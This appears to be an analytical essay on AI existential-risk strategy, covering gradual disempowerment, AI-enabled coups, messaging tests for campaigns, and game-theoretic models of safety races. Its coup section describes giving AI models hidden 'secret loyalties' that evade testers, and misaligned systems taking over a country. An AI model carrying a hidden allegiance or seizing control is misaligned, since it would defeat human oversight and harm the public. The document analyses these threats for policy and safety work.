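Kasirzadeh also considers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators in each sector could share data and watch for thresholds, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves it to others to work out where those thresholds lie. Until someone does, a strategist can't tell whether reducing fraud by a tenth would move society away from collapse or make no difference. She limits her claim in a footnote, stating that not all social risks have existential implications.

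### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different slow scenario, which needs no blackout or riot and better explains why the damage would be permanent. The paper first asks why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately control them through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The paper argues that the larger reason is that these institutions can't run without people, and that we overlook this because we have never seen them do so.

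The mechanism is clearest in states. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. Once AI systems do most of the work and staff the security forces, and most tax comes from their owners' profits, the government loses those reasons to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their people.

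Something similar could happen in the economy. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so companies mostly make what people want to buy. If wages disappear, people lose most of their influence over what companies make. Culture has had its own safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers eventually dies out. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

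None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Early wage gains would not show that the danger had passed, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues think people's attempts to use one institution to correct another could backfire. If a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people could eat, but the government they relied on for that income would no longer depend on them. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying for more automation and persuading the public to support it.

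How bad the result would be depends on how far the process goes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, even luxuriously, while having less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure food or land because AI systems outbid them. The researchers regard even the comfortable version as an enormous loss of human potential, since humanity could no longer direct its resources toward ends it chose.

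The strength of the argument depends on whether dependence matters more than deliberate control. The evidence is mixed. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, although it had been one for a long time before. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, who mostly don't work, because pensioners vote. That suggests votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to be pensioners themselves, and the officials who pay them are human. Nobody has tested how well votes would protect people without such workers and human officials.

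Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to both slow scenarios. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Technologies have usually provoked organised resistance, which can slow or reverse a trend. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to set off major conflict, just as a rumour of insolvency can bring down a sound bank.

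This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenarios run, but both include some resistance. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes and protests will lose their force as AI replaces the people who take part. If they are right, resistance could work well now and hardly at all in twenty years, which gives strategists more reason to act early than a smooth decline would. Jedlička's conflicts could also go badly, for example if a government frightened of unrest automated its police sooner.

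### Coups with few accomplices

Gradual disempowerment happens without anyone planning it, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how someone could deliberately use AI to seize power within a country. Today even dictators depend on other people, according to the paper's summary. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will follow him and officials who will keep working afterwards, and any of them can refuse or warn someone.

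The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies three ways such systems would make a coup easier, each of which removes the plotter's need for the cooperation of some group of people.

In a *singular loyalty* scenario, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A plotter who depends on an army of people has to win over or frighten enough of them to overcome their consciences, but an army of AI systems that all follow one person's instructions might have no conscience to overcome. He needs only the people who put the systems in place, and they may believe they are just making the government more efficient.

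A plotter wouldn't need to hold office to give AI models *secret loyalties*. Someone who can influence how a developer trains its models could give them a hidden allegiance that testers would find hard to detect. Ministries and armies might then install the models in good faith. The conspiracy would need only a few people at one company, where it used to need officers throughout the army.

If a handful of people have *exclusive access* to the most capable AI, and nobody else has anything comparable, they can use it to plan, find weaknesses in military computer systems and design weapons without recruiting strategists or hackers who might talk. The rest of the government may not know what these people can do.

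*AI-enabled coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that people could use AI to stage a coup even in established democracies. The most likely plotters are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Such a coup would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Seizing even a powerful country doesn't permanently limit humanity's potential if other countries can still oppose the new regime or its own people can eventually remove it. But a coup might also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems turned out to be misaligned, they would then control the country. By this argument, a coup is a serious risk factor even for someone who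 cares only about misaligned AI.

### Extinction is permanent, but is anything else?

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hutchinson (2026) asks whether strategists shifted their focus towards power concentration for good reasons. Longtermists give great weight to how the far future goes. Many of them used to work on preventing extinction, and she thinks they now often work on dangers that they don't expect to kill everyone.

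Her challenge rests on how hard it is to affect the distant future on purpose. The effects of most actions fade, often within years and almost always within centuries, as laws are repealed and empires fall. Extinction is an obvious exception because it is permanent. So a longtermist who turns from extinction to politics needs some reason to think a political outcome would also last.

Hutchinson gives several reasons that could justify the change. AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected ten years ago, so a takeover by an AI with alien goals seems less likely to her. AI has progressed too fast for governments to keep up, but slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control superintelligence. The American federal government opposes safety legislation and has less respect for the separation of powers than she would have expected. Dictatorships have often ended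 when the dictator died, but that might change if AGI made some form of immortality possible.

She also lists causes that would explain the shift without justifying it. The turnover of OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power in the industry more visible. American politics has become more tribal. Opposing extreme concentrations of power wins more allies than talking about extinction, so people have an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise power. One commenter thought this public appeal could explain the whole change. If so, concern about concentrated power has distracted even the strategists, the people best placed to notice. But another commenter thought the community's focus on extinction two or three years earlier had been unusually narrow, which would make some of the shift a return to normal.

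Hutchinson now ranks non-extinction risks somewhat higher than she used to, but says she is nervous that she is partly deferring to the mood around her.

William MacAskill replied that AI safety determines who guides the future and was never mainly about extinction. He thinks our species will probably survive if AI takes control, and that AI-run civilisation will spread to the stars whether or not humans survive. He argues that a superintelligence would need almost none of its resources to keep humans alive, since present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. It would be enough for a few AI systems to care slightly about us, or to want to keep a promise or study us. He puts the chance that humans survive past 2100 after losing control at over 50%, and maybe 80% or more.

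He thinks there is less than a 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, because even if a pandemic killed everyone, another technological species would probably evolve. He thinks there is more than a 50% chance that some event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of what Earth's civilisation becomes, though the chance is lower if the effect has to be predictable.

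Several readers had doubts. Tristan Katz thought there were compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result if AI disempowers humanity, and asked whether MacAskill was counting imaginable outcomes or probable ones. Linch mostly agreed with MacAskill but expected a takeover to kill either under 5% of people or over 95%. A third reader wondered whether the 1% figure accounted for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which existing immune systems might not recognise) or for weapons not yet invented.

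MacAskill's reply is another reason not to limit existential risk to extinction, since counting survivors would miss a future in which AI systems rule and a few million humans live on as a curiosity. But it doesn't show that a human coup is comparable. His two percentages concern events of very different sizes, since even making the future slightly worse could meaningfully affect its value. A human regime would also have to last. An AI ruler could copy itself and would never have to die, whereas a human ruler would need AI to last as long and would then depend on it.

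Other commenters questioned Hutchinson's premise that preventing extinction obviously has a lasting effect. Ben Millwood observed that this holds only if the risk is high now and later becomes permanently very low. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% per century, a civilisation saved today would survive only another ten centuries on average. People who expect the risk to fall usually argue that space settlement would put humanity beyond the reach of any single disaster, but settlement might protect a regime or an ideology in the same way. Millwood still thought it reasonable to believe that extinction is special.

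Vasco Grilo added that a campaign's effects aren't permanent just because its outcome is. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts for ever, the campaign for it may have brought it forward by only three to ten years. The same goes for a law against secret loyalties in AI, so its supporters should ask what would have happened without their campaign.

### A test for sorting present harms

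These arguments suggest three questions to ask about a present harm before treating it as part of existential risk:

- *Scale*: at its worst, would it affect all of humanity, or nearly all?
- *Permanence*: could people never undo it?
- *Feedback loop*: as it grows, does it weaken whoever would otherwise correct it?

The question about feedback matters most, because feedback could explain how a harm grows from its present size and becomes permanent. Jedlička's criticism applies here, so finding a loop that makes things worse isn't enough unless the loop is stronger than whatever counteracts it. A harm that fails the test may still be a risk factor, and how much it matters then depends on its size.

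| | Scale | Permanence | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Only if it spans the world or protects a regime with no rivals | Possible | Strong when it targets opponents |
| Job loss | Only if AI replaces nearly all work | Possible | Strong late in the process, weak now |
| Biased lending | No | Unlikely | Present but narrow |

**Surveillance** passes this test most clearly, though only in some of its uses. A state that can identify everyone at a protest faces fewer protests the next year, and can then watch people more closely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research that found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, under democracies as well as autocracies. But mistaken arrests like the one in Detroit don't reinforce themselves this way, because they embarrass the police and give critics an example to cite. The two problems can even call for opposite remedies.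 Making facial recognition equally accurate for everyone would remove an injustice but also give a future dictator a better tool. An existential-risk strategist should care more about who may use it, and against whom, than about how accurate it is.

**Job loss** is harder to place. If a tenth of workers lost their jobs to AI this year, they would be angry and would still have votes and relatives with jobs, so governments would have to respond. The loop starts to matter when so few people work that a strike would have no effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this path to the point where people can't afford to survive, and places much of the remedy downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A state-paid income would meet those needs, but by Kulveit and colleagues' argument, it could leave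 people with even less leverage. For existential risk, the form of help matters at least as much as the amount. Giving people shares in AI companies that no government can take back might weaken the loop, but retraining a few thousand call-centre workers would not.

**Biased lending** also creates a loop. A bank's model turns down applicants from a poor district, who then build up less wealth and shorter credit histories, and the next model learns from those records and turns down more of them. This can continue for generations and do great damage to the people affected. It would become an existential catastrophe only if it spread far beyond lending and left those who profit from it able to block any correction permanently, and by then the danger would be their power. The lending loop doesn't affect the courts, the legislature or rival banks. A regulator could still order the bank to withdraw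 its model, and years of unfair refusals would not make that order harder to enforce.

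## Campaigning on near-term harms to win support for catastrophic-risk policy

A present harm that adds nothing to existential risk can still matter to strategists, because the people it angers can vote. Parents who fear what chatbots do to their children might help to pass a law that also makes developers test for much worse dangers. This is the coalition argument for campaigning on near-term harms, and it needs three premises:

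1. Voters and legislators respond more strongly to near-term harms than to the risk of extinction.
2. The policies that these concerns lead people to support also reduce catastrophic risk.
3. People keep up their support until legislators adopt the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk.

If only the first is true, existential-risk campaigners who take up near-term harms will win votes for somebody else's cause.

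### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for the coalition argument. It is the source of the message test in which extinction mobilised people least, and Rowan Emslie is one of its four authors. All four work for organisations that campaign or advocate: the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had an interest in finding a message that works, but not obviously in this one, since they say that warnings of mortal danger were what moved them.

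In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method makes people choose between messages, unlike the ratings Hoes and Gilardi used.

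Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Some catastrophic-risk policies may therefore not need to rely on another issue for support.

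The test has several weaknesses. It only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages may still persuade some people despite coming last. Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one odd message about an AI therapist, and the wording of the extinction messages may also have lowered their score. Participants said what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to write to a senator.

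Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Their point about politics seems stronger. In various polls, around 60% say that losing control of AI concerns them, yet AI ranks low when people list important problems. When few voters treat an issue as important, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens.

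In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes laws that limit AI development, describes a large study by a British group with similar results. He reports that messages about extinction largely failed, those about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage did better, and those about job loss and harm to children motivated people to act.

King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* confirms the concern about jobs with an independent survey from May 2026, which included a representative sample of 2,000 members of the public. Half of the public expected job losses from AI to do more economic damage than a normal recession, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*. But people worried somewhat less about their own jobs than about jobs in general, which fits poorly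 with the theory that a danger has to feel personal to worry people. The survey was about the future of work, so it can't show whether people would have worried less about extinction.

Campaigners may be able to talk about both near-term harms and catastrophic risks. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which participants reacted to messages as they heard them. The message that worked with conservative and liberal men and women began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would react this way. But if the result holds up, campaigners may do better to raise extinction at the end of a conversation than at the start.

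### What four popular and unpopular measures would do

Winning votes helps only if the votes go to the right policies. The next table compares four measures, and its last column is a rough judgment.

| Measure | Near-term concerns that support it | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rules for minors | Harm to children, mental health, relationships | Almost none from age limits; some from testing before release |
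| Data-centre limits | Electricity bills, water, pollution | Tiny if local; possibly large if national and combined with export controls |
| Mandatory audits | Harm to children, bias, privacy | Moderate, if auditors can examine internal models |
| Ceiling on frontier training | Job loss, to some extent | Potentially the largest, if it holds worldwide |

**Chatbot rules for minors** have obvious appeal. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 69% of parents worried about their children having a romantic relationship with an AI. But an age limit only restricts who may talk to a model and doesn't change how the model is trained. It would not have affected the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents had no users. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that parental controls and similar fixes could pacify the public without improving anyone's ability to govern AI. They hope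 that outrage over teenage suicides will instead lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers.

**Data-centre limits** already have the support of a large movement. More than 230 environmental groups have asked Congress for a national moratorium (TechSpot, *Over 230 environmental groups across the US are asking Congress to halt*). The campaign group Food & Water Watch (2026) blames data centres for higher energy and water use and for adding to household electricity rates, which rose 31% between 2020 and 2025. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Clearly, people hate data centers* that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has admitted how unpopular the buildings are.

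The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI himself, doubts that the campaign against data centres makes anyone safer, because companies that meet local opposition mostly build elsewhere. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked centres were built elsewhere. Developers train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has stopped one. Limits on other data centres mostly make existing AI slower and more expensive to use. He also fears that voters will count a moratorium as "doing something about AI", so anyone who later proposes rules for frontier models will have to win support for a second AI bill. If he is right, the data-centre campaign distracts from existential risk, though he calls these views speculative.

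Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls. A bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 comes fairly close. It would halt data centre construction until federal safeguards are in place. ZNetwork's *Is the AI Industry Reformable* lists restrictions on AI exports among the bill's demands, along with privacy, civil rights and a share of the gains for American workers. Developers could still train models in existing data centres, so the bill's value for existential risk would depend largely on what the safeguards required.

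Mandatory audits are probably the best candidate for a shared policy, but the kind of audit matters. A coalition could win a law that lets auditors check whether a companion chatbot encourages self-harm but doesn't give them the deeper access needed to look for hidden aims.

**A ceiling on frontier training** gets the least help from near-term concerns because it would leave every existing chatbot and hiring tool in use. The best near-term reason to support it is concern about jobs, since more capable models can replace more people. The coalition argument therefore works poorly for the measure that, of the four, does the most to prevent a dangerous system from being built.

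### Whether allies stay

Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI to the environment, where campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually grew into one lasting agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic and accept that AI may not follow the same path. Joint campaigns on AI have a short record, with mixed results.

In the spring of 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Child-safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general and AI safety organisations opposed the ban, each for their own reasons. In June Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had campaigned for children and musicians, negotiated a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting those two groups. If she had stuck to the compromise, opponents of the ban would have lost an important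 Republican ally. But she soon decided that the exemptions were too weak, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The coalition held while its members only had to oppose the ban, but they would have to agree on a law's contents to pass one together.

The exemptions have since come back. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI rules but spare those on child safety. Ng supports a later White House proposal that would override any state law limiting AI development but let states control zoning and enforce general consumer-protection laws. Opponents of data centres could still block a building, and parents would keep some protection for their children, but supporters of a state cap on training would get nothing. An offer like this can break up a coalition even if its members' views stay the same.

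California's record suggests that catastrophic-risk laws may not always need such a coalition. In the autumn of 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed the state's catastrophic-risk act and a separate law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that strong AI policy requires mobilising people over everyday harms. That claim seems too strong for a transparency law like California's, but it may well be true of a measure that costs developers more.

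Potential allies may also distrust existential-risk campaigners. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) urges political organisers to reject the way AI companies talk about safety, which it calls "more marketing than principled concern". An organiser who accepts this will be suspicious of anyone who joins a protest about water and then brings up superintelligence.

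Existential-risk campaigners can rely less on their allies continuing to campaign with them if they ask for the general measure first. A bill to protect children could require independent testing of every highly capable model, so the allies wouldn't need to support a second bill. Legislators may still narrow the requirement to chatbots before they vote, so the existential-risk campaigners would have to watch the wording as well as the vote count.

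### The case for a single message

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has chosen not to campaign this way. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) says its one objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Legislators form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI fears that they would bargain any law meant to keep humanity alive down to a useless compromise. It thinks they will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

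MIRI gives three reasons for being blunt. First, many other organisations already build coalitions, and many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but say something milder in public. Second, audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and notice when someone is manipulating them. Third, a milder message won't persuade anyone to do something as drastic as stopping AI development. MIRI accepts that some people will stop inviting it to meetings. Its fallback request is for an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt development later.

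This disagreement with Trippenbach and colleagues is partly about audiences. They measured the public, whereas MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers and their staff. An earlier MIRI strategy update (2024) reported that both the public and policymakers had been more receptive in 2023 than it expected. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened one forum by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. A senator who already asks that question doesn't need to hear about near-term harms first, though he may need voters' support before he acts.

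MIRI has since done much of what it planned. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the short book for general readers that the strategy had proposed. It became a New York Times bestseller. Some critics found the argument clear and alarming, while reviewers in The New York Times and New Scientist dismissed it. That November MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training. The book's sales show that the blunt message can find an audience, but not whether it can win a vote in Congress.

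Whether MIRI's approach is right depends mostly on how useful partial measures are. If nothing short of a worldwide halt will prevent extinction, two years spent campaigning for an audit law are wasted unless the law leads to a halt. Someone who thinks auditors have a fair chance of catching a dangerous system in time should be willing to compromise. Relying on a single message is also risky if events seem to contradict it. One reader of MIRI's update worried that if researchers made apparent progress on alignment, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other arguments. MIRI's first reason for its strategy is that others are already building coalitions, so the strategy doesn't imply that they should stop.

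### Honesty and open disagreement

MIRI's remark about people who say one thing in private and another in public leads to the moral objection that advocates shouldn't campaign on concerns they don't think are important. A campaigner who thinks data centres' water use is trivial, but protests about it to slow AI down, misleads her allies about what she believes and what she will do next.

Masley makes this objection from inside the AI safety movement. He thinks many popular claims about data centres and water are wrong. He argues that people who warn about superintelligence already ask the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they must not mislead anyone about things that are easy to check. He also expects bad statistics to attract recruits who don't check them. As far as he knows, no AI safety group is using such statistics.

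Ng also objects, though he deeply disagrees with people who fear extinction from AI. He respects those whose fear is sincere, but not organisations that survey the public to find whatever turns it against AI. His letter shows how opponents can use a campaign's published ranking of alarming messages to cast doubt on every concern in it, including the sincere ones.

The objection rules out false claims and feigned concern, but not campaigning on a problem that is important but less so. An existential-risk strategist can care about teenage suicides and say so without deceiving anyone, as long as she is also open about what worries her most.

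In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest that people with different priorities could work together through incompletely theorised agreements. The idea comes from constitutional law, where people settle on a particular decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. This makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For AI, they suggest measures against disinformation, which one person might support to protect the next election and another because a confused society would respond badly to a larger danger. Limits on surveillance could protect privacy now and make it harder for one generation to impose its values permanently.

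Such an agreement avoids the honesty objection if everyone gives their real reasons. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence came close to one. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, who presumably have different political philosophies. But signing a statement is much easier than voting on a bill.

Stix and Maas also point out several drawbacks of such an agreement. It can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits, and it may suddenly break down over a new question. It can end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The two sides may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on specific measures. For audits, that means deciding in advance which models auditors may examine and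 what they must test for.

Some advocates of unity cite the scientists whose opposition to missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But those scientists shared an understanding of nuclear deterrence, so their success is better evidence for cooperation among people who agree than among people who don't.

AlgorithmWatch is a good test of the proposal because it works on present harms and says it also takes long-term risks seriously. It is pessimistic about cooperation. Loi and colleagues argue that longtermists multiply even a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future people, so no violation of rights today can count for as much. They also object that the probabilities are personal judgments about something that has never happened. They say genuine dialogue is impossible as long as this method dominates.

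An incompletely theorised agreement is meant for this kind of dispute, but it doesn't remove the worry about loyalty. AlgorithmWatch could reasonably expect an ally who reasons this way to give up a protection against discrimination whenever that made extinction slightly less likely. Existential-risk campaigners can reply that many of them don't reason this way. MIRI thinks superintelligence is likely to kill people who are alive now, so its case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or trillions of future people.

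Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermism suits AI companies because it concentrates on risks that don't threaten their profits. That may be true of alignment research, but a ceiling on training would probably cost those companies far more than a bias audit. AlgorithmWatch wants attention on systems already in use, so it is unlikely to champion a ceiling. But it objects to treating AGI as inevitable rather than as an outcome that policy can promote or avoid, and MIRI is asking governments to avoid AGI.

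## How competition changes developers' safety choices

A worldwide limit on training, which MIRI wants, would apply to every developer at once. Without one, each developer decides for itself how much time to spend on safety, and a developer with close rivals may feel that it has very little. The best argument for existential-risk strategists to understand competition is that a method for making AI safe helps only if the leading developer has time to use it.

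Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and its next system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe (all numbers here are invented). One safety method would cut the risk to 2% but take six months. Another would cut it only to 10% but take two months. A funder who ignores competition will pay for the first method. But if the developer refuses to fall behind, it will never use that method, and the risk will stay at 20%, when the faster method would have cut it to 10%.

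Knowing about competition passes the value-of-information test because it changes what the funder should pay for. She doesn't need much detail, though, since knowing only that leads tend to be short is enough for her to favour methods that are quick to apply. She therefore has good reason to understand roughly how competition works, but much less reason to follow every new model release.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

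Race incentives are rewards for finishing first that lead competitors to take fewer precautions than they would alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of these incentives, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

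Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them *D*. When the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

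- It can accept second place. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own precautions to win. Because it starts *D* behind, it has to go slightly below a safety level of *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − *D*.

The follower gains by cutting if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. If the leader is any safer than *D*/*e*, the follower will overtake it. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the follower never gains by cutting, and the leader can afford complete safety. The leader's safety level is therefore the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*, which is the rule that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a gap of 0.2, it works out as follows:

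| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The leader is equally far ahead in all three rows, and only the enmity between the teams differs. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader tries to keep a safety level of 0.6. The follower would get 0.3 from staying in second place but almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it overtakes, and the leader has to cut its precautions in response. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the final level through a series of small cuts like this.

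With an enmity of 0.5, the leader gets 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both had kept to complete safety, the leader would still have won, but it would have got 1 and the follower 0.5. Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement to keep to complete safety. With an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing when the leader succeeds, however safely, so it has no reason to sign.

Doubling the lead has the same effect on the leader's safety as halving the enmity, since only the ratio of the two matters. In practice, helping the more careful team pull ahead may do less good than making peace, because it could anger the other team and so cancel some or all of the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards approaches where cutting corners gains a team little.

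### More teams and more information

The full model allows any number of teams and draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than recklessness, because abandoning every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. The next table applies the paper's method to a race with a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
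|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger mainly because they shrink the gap between the top two teams. With two teams, the leader is ahead by 0.67 on average, and with five by only 0.33. But if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

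Surprisingly, teams can have more reason to cut safety when they know how close the race is. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little to gain from a small cut, because the cut probably won't change who wins, and it adds to the danger if the team would have won anyway. But if two teams know they are almost level, they also know that a small cut could decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard because everyone would be better off not knowing.

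In the model, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. But when enmity is low and recklessness counts for more than skill, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers are less ignorant now, because they publish test scores with each major release and so have a fair idea of how they compare with each other.

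The model shows that careful people who all want to avoid a disaster can still choose to run a large risk of one, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, and nobody knows whether that is true of superintelligence. It also assumes that precautions never make a product better, although a company can lose customers to a rival whose AI agents are easier to control.

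### Waiting until the technology is safer

In this model, teams run the race only once and learn nothing along the way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) changes that assumption. It models two states competing over a dangerous technology. Each state can use the technology now or wait until it has learned how to reduce the risks.

When competitors can wait to use a risky technology, a close race is no longer always the most dangerous. If the state that is behind is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But if it is very hostile and not far behind, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up would make it more careful and lower the shared risk. A policy that widens the gap just enough to make a rival desperate could therefore be more dangerous than one that keeps the gap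 small or makes it very large.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the risk of a disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer will release its most powerful system only if the chance of a disaster is below 20%, and otherwise sells an older system with a 5% chance. If researchers cut the powerful system's risk from 30% to 15%, the developer releases it, and the risk to everyone else rises from 5% to 15%. Cutting it to 3% would have made everyone safer. The developer's choice resembles what economists call risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

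This matters only for systems that developers are still holding back. If a company has already released its most powerful system, making that system safer can't prompt its release. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of partial fixes for systems that a company wants to sell but still considers too risky to release, rather than an argument against safety research in general.

### When the winner also loses

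Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that AI developers are in an arms race, however fast they are going. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she asks whether going fast would benefit even a developer that cared only about itself.

Grace starts with an ordinary arms race. Two players can each build weapons at a cost of 1. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. The table below shows one player's average payoff when that chance is 0%, 50% and 100%.

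| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | +9 at 0%; −1 at 50%; −11 at 100% | −1 at 0%; −6 at 50%; −11 at 100% |
| **Hold back** | 0 at every level | −10 at every level |

When there is no danger, building is better whatever the rival does, so both players build and end up at −1, although they could have had 0 by both holding back. When disaster is certain, holding back is better whatever the rival does, since a player that builds loses everything plus one extra unit. When the chance of disaster is 50%, the best choice is to copy the rival. Holding back is better if the rival holds back (0 against −1), and building is better if the rival builds (−6 against −10).

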